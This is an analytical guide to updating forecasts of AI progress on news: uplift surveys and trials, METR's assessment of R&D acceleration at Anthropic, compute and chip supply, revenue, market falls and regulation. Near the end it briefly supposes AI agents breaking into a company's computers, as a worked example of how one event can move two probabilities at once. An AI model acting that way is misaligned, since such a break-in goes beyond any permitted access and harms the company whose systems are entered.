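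Controlled trials measure how long developers take with and without AI instead of relying on guesses, and they have given much lower figures. A METR study from February 2026, which Lifland and colleagues used in their August forecast, found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The study also came out before Claude Mythos Preview and later models. For the developers and tools it covered, it is better evidence than a poll, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff in October.

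The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be higher, since AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or lower, since supervising AI takes time. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

Only the fourth measure describes what forecasters of AI progress need to know. It is also the hardest to observe, because it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

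### What a 1.7x acceleration requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress is much more than a 1.7x gain in researchers' productivity. She works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment and saw only the public version.

AI progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. AI assistants speed up only the progress in algorithms. If algorithms provided half of progress at the old pace, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If they provided two thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

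Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. In general, the labour uplift needed is

(1 + (A − 1)/s)^(1/w)

where A is the overall acceleration, s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and w is the weight of labour in research, which is 0.5 in Cotra's model. For an acceleration of 1.7x, this gives:

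| Weight of labour (w) | Uplift needed if algorithms provided two thirds of progress | Uplift needed if they provided half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8x | 3.5x |
| 0.5 | 4.2x | 5.8x |
| 0.3 | 11x | 19x |

With a weight of 0.5, a labour uplift of 1.7x raises the overall pace by only 15–20%. Greenblatt's forecasts fit this calculation. Lifland and colleagues report that he had privately estimated a labour uplift of 1.7x, and thezvi reports that he expected an overall speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

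The required uplift from AI also rises over time. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring, but they cannot hire much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that Anthropic now needs an uplift of about 10x to make progress twice as fast. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day, which would achieve more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten.

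Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's employees report about 12x. This agreement with the calculation should count for little, since reasonable assumptions in the table give anything from 3x to 19x, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The calculation is more useful as a test of consistency. With Cotra's equal weights, a labour uplift of 2x gives an acceleration of only 1.2x or 1.3x. A forecaster who believes that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast but researchers only twice as productive therefore has to explain how both can be true.

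### Forecasting from uplift

In August, Lifland and colleagues used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, to forecast the Automated Coder (AC). Since an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing, they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially until it reaches the level needed for AC:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

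Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which kinds of news would move this date:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
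| Uplift is now 1.2x, the top of the range in METR's trial | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32x | September 2028 |

The choice between the survey and the trial moves the date by twenty months, while raising the requirement from 20x to 32x delays it by only about four. If someone entered the 12x from October's polls as a coding uplift, AC would be four months away, so the forecast depends heavily on whether employees exaggerate.

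Exaggeration distorts estimates of the doubling time less than estimates of the gain itself. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always report twice the true gain, the true gain grew from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still twelvefold. The bias cancels out unless it is growing too, for example because employees have become more excited about the newest models.

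Twelvefold growth in seven months is a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues used a longer doubling time of about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

The assumption of exponential growth is also doubtful. Respondents to METR's May survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The gain over working without AI therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but at the rate they expected, the next doubling would take about twenty. Lifland and colleagues think growth is more likely to be faster than exponential. Most recent AI forecasts were too low, which supports their view, but a trend in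 survey answers is weak evidence for whether growth will be slower or faster than exponential.

The group combined this uplift model with forecasts based on time horizons and revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. In August, Kokotajlo's own median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, METR's staff interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staffing figures, internal uplift surveys and records of spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests because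 it considered the information too sensitive.

The central measurement is the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Within METR's broader range of 1.3x to 3x, most of the project's staff settled on about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 for well-specified tasks.

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7x in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's benchmark figure of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. A forecaster who had already updated on the 1.7x figure should therefore treat 1.9x as a small revision. The larger news was that outsiders had checked the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

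METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the *current* acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. Applying the same share to METR's low and high cases for the overall pace gives about 1.2x and 2.6x. The share is also uncertain, so a forecaster should use a range throughout her calculations.

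Even if training compute is ruled out, other inputs could explain the acceleration. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more computing power for experiments or pay for better training data. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. METR had data on several of these inputs and still favoured AI as the main cause, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

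Naam also points out that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which fits METR's caution that the company's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than Anthropic's measured pace, the 1.9x falls to about 1.6x. Reasoning models are a less convincing explanation. Epoch AI credits them with an earlier acceleration, but they appeared during METR's baseline period, so they had already raised the pace METR used for comparison.

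Another reason for doubt is that the AECI relies on easily checked tasks, and success on them can make AI look more useful than it is. In March, METR reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes to their projects that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

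METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Employees told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A forecaster can take these findings as moderate evidence against an early slowdown, but they don't show that the pace will double again.

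### What the AI Futures Project did with the surprise

METR's findings did not fit the AI Futures Project's model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model's probability of a 1.7x AI-driven speedup by November was below 4%. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that such a speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They responded by filtering the model. It produces many simulated futures, each with different settings, and they kept only those that matched the estimated acceleration. This is Bayes' rule in another form, since simulations that could not have produced the evidence drop out. The group then compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

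| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, with a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026 as well | Later than February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point keeps rising as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
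| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues also used a toy model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software can sustain the feedback loop without more hardware. That would put SAR in 2027. They expect SAR that year and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028.

The agreement among the methods in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on METR's report, Anthropic's ratings of its own automation, or Anthropic employees' self-reports, so an error in one of these sources would affect several methods at once. Most of the simple methods also leave out any further speedup from automation, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than they give. Still, they show that a forecaster can reach late 2027 or 2028 without trusting the full model.

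Filtering is the right calculation if the model's structure is sound and only its settings were uncertain. But when a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the few simulations that remain after filtering may have matched the event for the wrong reasons. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. The early P-Zero results on checkable tasks fit that assumption, but METR's finding that the tests AI designed were of no use to its staff fits it much less well.

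A forecaster should therefore also ask whether another model predicted the event better. Suppose she gives the AI Futures model a 90% chance of being right and a rival 10%, and the acceleration had a 4% chance under the first model and a 40% chance under the rival. The rival might, for example, be a model in which automated coding produces a large one-off gain, after which research is limited by how many experiments the company can run. The probability that the AI Futures model was right and the acceleration would happen was 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%. For the rival, it was 0.1 × 40% = 4%. Her probability for the rival therefore rises from 10% to 4 / (3.6 + 4) ≈ 53%.

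| | AI Futures model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Chance it gave to the acceleration | 4% | 40% |
| Probability after the report | 47% | 53% |
| Chance of SAR by the end of 2027, after the report (invented) | 90% | 40% |

She gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 90% chance if she only filters the first model, but 64% if she weights both models. Even if she had started with only 5% on the rival model, its probability would rise to 34%, which is too much to ignore. A different rival could make the date earlier instead, for example if it assumed that automated coding matters more to research than the AI Futures model does.

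The acceleration may also be smaller than the estimate. Suppose a report like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing if AI had sped up progress by 1.7x or more, and a 10% chance if the speedup was smaller. Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's August model, which gave a speedup of 1.7x or more a 4% probability, should raise that probability to only 20% after reading the report. To justify the filter's dates, she would have to trust the report more or the model's old probabilities less.

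Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model's settings and structure, but called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. Until they know what went wrong, the filtered date of February 2027 deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations. The group's own forecast of some time in 2027 is broad enough to allow for error in that date.

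### Who should have been surprised

Mowshowitz argues that the report should have surprised few people because the companies had already disclosed so much. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If forecasters had believed the companies, they needed to update only slightly in November.

Still, people had reason to discount those disclosures, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fast progress makes a company look valuable. METR had no shares to sell. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its conclusion also went against what its staff had expected, which makes it stronger evidence than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it. A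 forecaster who had reasonably discounted the companies' claims could therefore justify a larger update than Mowshowitz made.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam uses published data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths in their own work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

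Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR times generally skilled people, but an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster, which could reduce the gap from 33-fold to three- or fourfold. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Naam's evidence on growth is therefore more important than the gap itself. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If this continues, AI's performance on real work will fall further behind its performance on benchmarks instead of catching up after a delay. Growth may look slow because employees give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate at any given task length. Naam's figures would then understate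 its progress.

METR's and Naam's findings can both be true. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping people, and an assistant that often fails on twenty-minute tasks can still save a lot of time if people notice its mistakes quickly. The internal data count more heavily against an early SAR, because a company that relied on automated researchers alone would need them to finish long, poorly defined projects without human help. A forecaster could reasonably accept that AI is greatly speeding up research today and still use Naam's figures to place SAR later than 2027. She should reconsider if time horizons on internal work begin to grow as fast as those on benchmarks.

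### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the team disagreed about some of it.

Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published much more detail. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that details of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

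Both positions concern what Anthropic should publish, but a forecaster needs to know how often a competent outside team with this much access would report a doubling if the real acceleration was small. That would probably not happen often, but the redactions prevent anyone else from finding a mistake in the 80% estimate or the analysis of bottlenecks. The forecaster can take the benchmark trend mostly at face value, since its figures are public, and discount the claims about causes and future limits more heavily.

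The redactions do not show that the hidden evidence is weak. KSL reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how fast progress was accelerating.

### When a company declares a threshold crossed

Some developers have written acceleration into their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions:

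- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The change is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

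The definition leaves room for disagreement. METR compared the current pace with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, which may have been higher. The benchmark estimate of 1.9x is just below the 2x threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. The first condition also counts an acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so the company could declare the threshold crossed before it measures a 2x acceleration. Only the overall pace has to double, so the threshold could be crossed with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x.

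Predicting when Anthropic will announce that it has crossed the threshold therefore partly means predicting the company's judgment and incentives. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the acceleration in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. A forecaster who has already taken METR's report and the stock market filing into account should barely change her forecast if Anthropic declares the threshold crossed in that analysis. She should change it more if Anthropic gives a different estimate of AI's share of the speedup and publishes enough data for others to check that estimate.

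## News about compute, chips, power and money

METR concluded that training compute did not drive Anthropic's acceleration, but compute still matters to a forecast. Developers need it both to train models and to test research ideas, so a company whose supply stopped growing would probably do both more slowly. Most news about compute is about planned spending, which can take years to produce a better model.

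| Step | Rough time | What often delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the money | Weeks to months | Higher interest rates, nervous lenders |
| Order and receive chips | Months to a year | Full factories, export rules |
| Build the site and connect it to power | One to several years | Permits, local opposition, too little grid capacity |
| Install and test the cluster | Months | Faulty parts, late equipment |
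| Train a model | Months | Failed runs, paying customers who need the same chips |
| Test and release it | Weeks to months | Safety problems, commercial timing |

Companies work on several of these steps at once, so the slowest one usually determines when new compute is available. Chips delivered to a building without electricity can't be used until the power arrives.

A forecaster can judge such news by whether it changes how much compute developers will have by a given date, so she needs to know how much her forecast already assumed. Halstead acknowledged in August that the AI Futures Project had not updated its model's input data since December, and that he now expected more AI investment than he had then. An announcement could therefore exceed what the model assumed and still fall short of what he expected.

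### Growth of 3x a year instead of 5x

Suppose a forecast assumes that compute grows 5x a year, and then news implies 3x. At that rate, developers would have 9 times today's compute after two years instead of 25 times. The original forecast would be 2.8 times too high, a gap equal to nearly eight months of growth at the old rate.

The effect on AI depends on how much progress comes from compute. Each tenfold increase in compute tends to multiply time horizons by roughly the same factor, so the number of doublings a year is proportional to the logarithm of compute's yearly growth. If that growth falls from 5x to 3x, the part of progress that depends on compute slows to 68% of its old pace (log 3 ÷ log 5). The table applies this to a milestone ten doublings away, with a doubling time of 4 months before the news.

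| Share of progress that depends on compute | New pace | New doubling time | Wait for the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.0 months | 40 months |
| One third | 89% | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| Half | 84% | 4.8 months | 48 months |
| All | 68% | 5.9 months | 59 months |

The same news delays the milestone by 5 months in the second row and by 19 months in the last. Cotra's examples, in which algorithms provided half or two thirds of past progress, seem to match the middle rows. But a shortage of compute would slow research on algorithms too.

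Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the last row. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves as companies run experiments, but new ideas get harder to find. When compute for experiments grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at a proportional rate, which gives

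horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and r is how much faster algorithms improve when experimental compute grows faster. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

They checked part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose larger and smaller versions use the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with γ about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

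Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model projected a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays are even longer.

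Those dates are now too late, because they start from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, which is less than four doublings short of a working month. At four months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Forecasters can still use the proportional relationship for milestones they expect after 2028.

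Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model also rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. They tried adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6x a year, and found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. That calculation leaves out AI's own work, which has since become much more important. METR expected a milder effect in its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because more investment in algorithms would partly make up for any compute shortage. A forecaster who thinks AI already does much of the research should therefore choose a row above the last one, but not the first, because automated researchers also need compute for their experiments.

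### DeepSeek and cheaper training

A discovery that makes training cheaper can change a forecast even if no one buys more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched the best American models at what appeared to be a tiny cost. *Nvidia's Huang Meets With Trump After DeepSeek Chaos*, published by Silicon, reports that markets lost $1 trillion the following Monday. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%.

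DeepSeek said the most commonly quoted cost, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Comparing that figure with an American company's whole budget made the efficiency gain look far larger than it was. US officials were also investigating whether DeepSeek had used restricted chips.

The release was good evidence that a company with limited access to the best chips could get close to the frontier. It did not show that AI would need fewer chips, though many investors concluded that it did. If a new method trains a given model with a tenth of the compute, a smaller company can use it to match what the leader had before, but the leader can also use it to train a model with ten times the effective compute. With a γ of 0.45, that would multiply the model's time horizon by 2.8, which is about six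 months of progress at the recent rate.

A new method can raise the frontier, spread access or do both, depending on who can use it. A published method can do both, but if the leaders had already found something similar, publication mainly helps everyone else. If the leader keeps its discovery secret, only the frontier moves.

A forecaster should also discount the efficiency gains she already expected. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year, although their 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x. A model that matches a year-old one with slightly less than a third of the compute is therefore roughly on trend.

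The fear of falling demand for chips did not last. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that by July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion, and its shares were up about 20% since the start of the year. Anyone who had cut their forecast of AI investment because of the crash would have had to raise it again within six months.

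### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

Spending plans can also make growth in compute look larger than it is. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it detailed more than $650 billion in computing deals but left the total blank, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Some estimates were already close to $1 trillion. The amended filing gave a total of about $895 billion, so most of the apparent increase probably came from fuller disclosure, not new compute.

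The contracts run as far as 2045. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, only about half of the money, roughly $450 billion, is due by the end of 2030. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If that spending grew by about 70% a year, it would use up the $450 billion by the end of 2030.

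With spending growing 1.7x a year, Anthropic would need the price of chips per calculation to fall nearly threefold every year to get 5x more compute annually, and prices have fallen far more slowly than that so far. The contracts alone do not support a forecast of 5x a year. But they are only a minimum, because Anthropic has another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed amounts and can sign more.

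Customers' and suppliers' plans also overlap. Moody's, a ratings agency, estimates that the five largest cloud companies have $2.8 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets, according to the Irish Times. Part of this pays for data centres whose capacity the companies will sell to Anthropic, so a forecaster who adds Anthropic's commitments to theirs counts some data centres twice.

A company's plans can slip if it cannot borrow. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes pressure on "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, after US interest rates rose in late summer. In November the cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale. But some of its suppliers are neoclouds, and their difficulties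 could delay its compute.

### Export rules and delivered chips

A change in export rules affects Chinese developers' compute only if it changes how many chips they receive. The United States restricted Nvidia's H100 chip in 2022, and Nvidia released the H800 to comply. After the government restricted the H800 in 2023, Nvidia developed the H20. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in July.

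Sims reports that Nvidia could sell its remaining stock, but that making more could take nine months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had no spare capacity, and Nvidia had switched its share of that capacity to other products. A forecast of Chinese compute for the end of 2025 should therefore have risen only by the compute in the remaining stock. Later production would mostly have displaced other chips, which would change who has compute more than the total amount.

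A ban can also stop fewer chips than it appears to. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was involved in smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If many smuggled chips have reached China, forecasters who relied on the official rules have underestimated Chinese compute, and stricter enforcement could matter more than a new rule.

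### Data centres that may not open in 2028

Local opposition and strained power grids have led some American politicians to call for pauses in data-centre construction. In early November 2026, the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put at risk around 30% of the capacity expected to open in the US in 2028, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*.

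This loss is smaller than it sounds, because the 30% applies only to one year's additions. If capacity were due to grow from 100 units to 160 during 2028 (invented numbers), losing 30% of the additions would leave 142 units at the end of the year, about three months behind schedule. If only a third of the threatened capacity were lost, the delay would be about one month.

The estimate gives no reason to change a forecast for 2027. Even in 2028, developers could build abroad, or protect their training runs by leaving less compute for customers. Pauses lasting several years would matter much more, because the shortfall would grow each year.

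### When revenue is evidence

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, which no benchmark can measure. Lifland and colleagues use it as one of their methods for forecasting the Automated Coder (AC). They fit an exponential curve to the leading AI company's annualised revenue and the ECI, in which revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points:

new revenue = old revenue × 10^(ECI gain ÷ 15)

They then guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching AC and calculate when it would reach that revenue. The curve links revenue to capability rather than to dates, so a slowdown in data-centre construction also slows the forecast revenue growth.

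They list several weaknesses. The curve ignores changes in how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on that compute. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the ECI. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than time horizons. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow soon and used 5–7x as its median for the current rate.

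Anthropic's filings show how far revenue and capability can diverge. The annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on the previous year or quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4x |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9x |
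| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5x |

By the formula, the second quarter's growth corresponds to a gain of 5.8 ECI points and the third quarter's to only 2.5, which would mean that progress slowed by more than half. But METR saw Anthropic's internal scores through October and found no such slowdown. thezvi attributes the weak quarter mainly to competition, since customers disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue falls when customers move to a rival, even if AI hasn't got worse, and models it has trained but not released bring in no revenue.

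A forecaster can reduce the first problem by adding up the revenue of all the leading companies. She still has to allow for price changes. For example, one recent Claude model completed tasks for 40% less than its predecessor. Some sales may also not reflect ordinary demand. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. These customers probably include rivals who used Claude's answers to train their own models.

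A forecaster should also check whether a report gives actual revenue or a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Headlines often use run rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion. Comparing last year's total with this year's run rate would therefore greatly exaggerate growth. Using a run rate also means assuming that customers will keep buying, and 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that the company's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September.

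Auditors have to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually not the quarterly ones, and a run rate quoted to a journalist may have had no outside check. Readers can also misjudge a company by using the wrong line of a filing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because investors valued Anthropic more highly, which raised the value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

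### What caused the market fall of November 2026

By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen more than 10% from its peak on 6 October. Investors were already worried about borrowing costs and whether AI spending would pay off when the Democrats won the midterm elections. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* linked the sharp fall of 5 November to fears that the election result would slow data-centre construction.

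On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. Stocks fell further on 20 November, when Nvidia lost 14%, and The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* attributes the fall to his resignation, the elections and doubts about spending. Three days later Nvidia reinstated him under pressure from President Trump. Its shares rose 31%, adding about $1 trillion to its value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026).

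The rebound in Nvidia's share price is a rough measure of how much Huang's departure had mattered. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the shares peaked at $239 in October and traded at $165 after his return, which implies a price of about $126 just before it. Roughly a third of the fall therefore reversed on the news of his reinstatement. Some of the rebound may have reflected relief that the White House was willing to support the company. Nobody can reliably divide the rest of the fall between the elections and the doubts about spending.

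None of these explanations involves slower progress in AI. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, the day the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3%.

### Share prices as evidence of AI progress

Share prices deserve some attention, because investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have reason to look for information that others have missed. But a share price reflects a company's expected profits, which can fall while AI improves if, for example, competition forces prices down. Share prices can therefore mislead forecasters who use them to measure AI progress. On 4 November, the largest cloud companies escaped the fall in technology shares because, according to CNA, investors thought slower construction might limit the companies' spending.

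Suppose a forecaster thinks a market fall of a certain size has a 50% chance of happening in a given year if AI progress is stalling and a 35% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4:1, so such a fall would raise a 20% probability of a stall to 26%. If she then learns that an election and a scandal explain much of the fall, the ratio moves closer to 1:1, because those events were about equally likely whether or not AI progress was stalling.

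A fall in share prices can still slow AI later by making it harder to raise money. In October, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that some investors' valuations of Anthropic had dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest share sale in history on 19 November. Unless companies start cancelling chip orders or delaying sites, the forecaster should widen her range for compute in 2028 and later, and keep her 2027 forecast unchanged.

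## News about regulation and company strategy

Laws, treaties and company pledges rarely change what is technically possible, but they can change how likely a deliberate slowdown is, which company reaches a milestone first, and which models the public sees. News about them therefore matters mainly for unconditional forecasts.

### How a slowdown enters the forecast

Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is 10% likely should forecast 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. If she raises the probability of a slowdown to 20% because of a new law, her forecast falls to 42%.

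The four-point fall is the 40-point gap between the two conditional probabilities multiplied by the 10-point rise in the chance of a slowdown. If she has set five points as the smallest change that matters, news must raise the chance of a slowdown by at least 12.5 points to be material.

Few announcements do that. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Suppose she thinks the bill has a 10% chance of passing and would raise the chance of a slowdown by 10 points if it became law. Its introduction then adds at most one point to the chance of a slowdown, which takes at most 0.4 points off her forecast. The effect is smaller if she already expected such a bill.

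An event that makes restrictions on AI more likely can also be evidence that AI is more capable, and the two effects on a forecast can cancel out. Suppose AI agents break into a company's computers, and a forecaster raises her chance of a slowdown from 10% to 20% and her chance of the milestone without a slowdown from 50% to 55%. If her chance of the milestone with a slowdown stays at 10%, her unconditional forecast is 46% both before the break-in (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%) and after it (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 10%). If she records only the unconditional forecast, her record won't show that both inputs changed.

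### Five tests for a law or pledge

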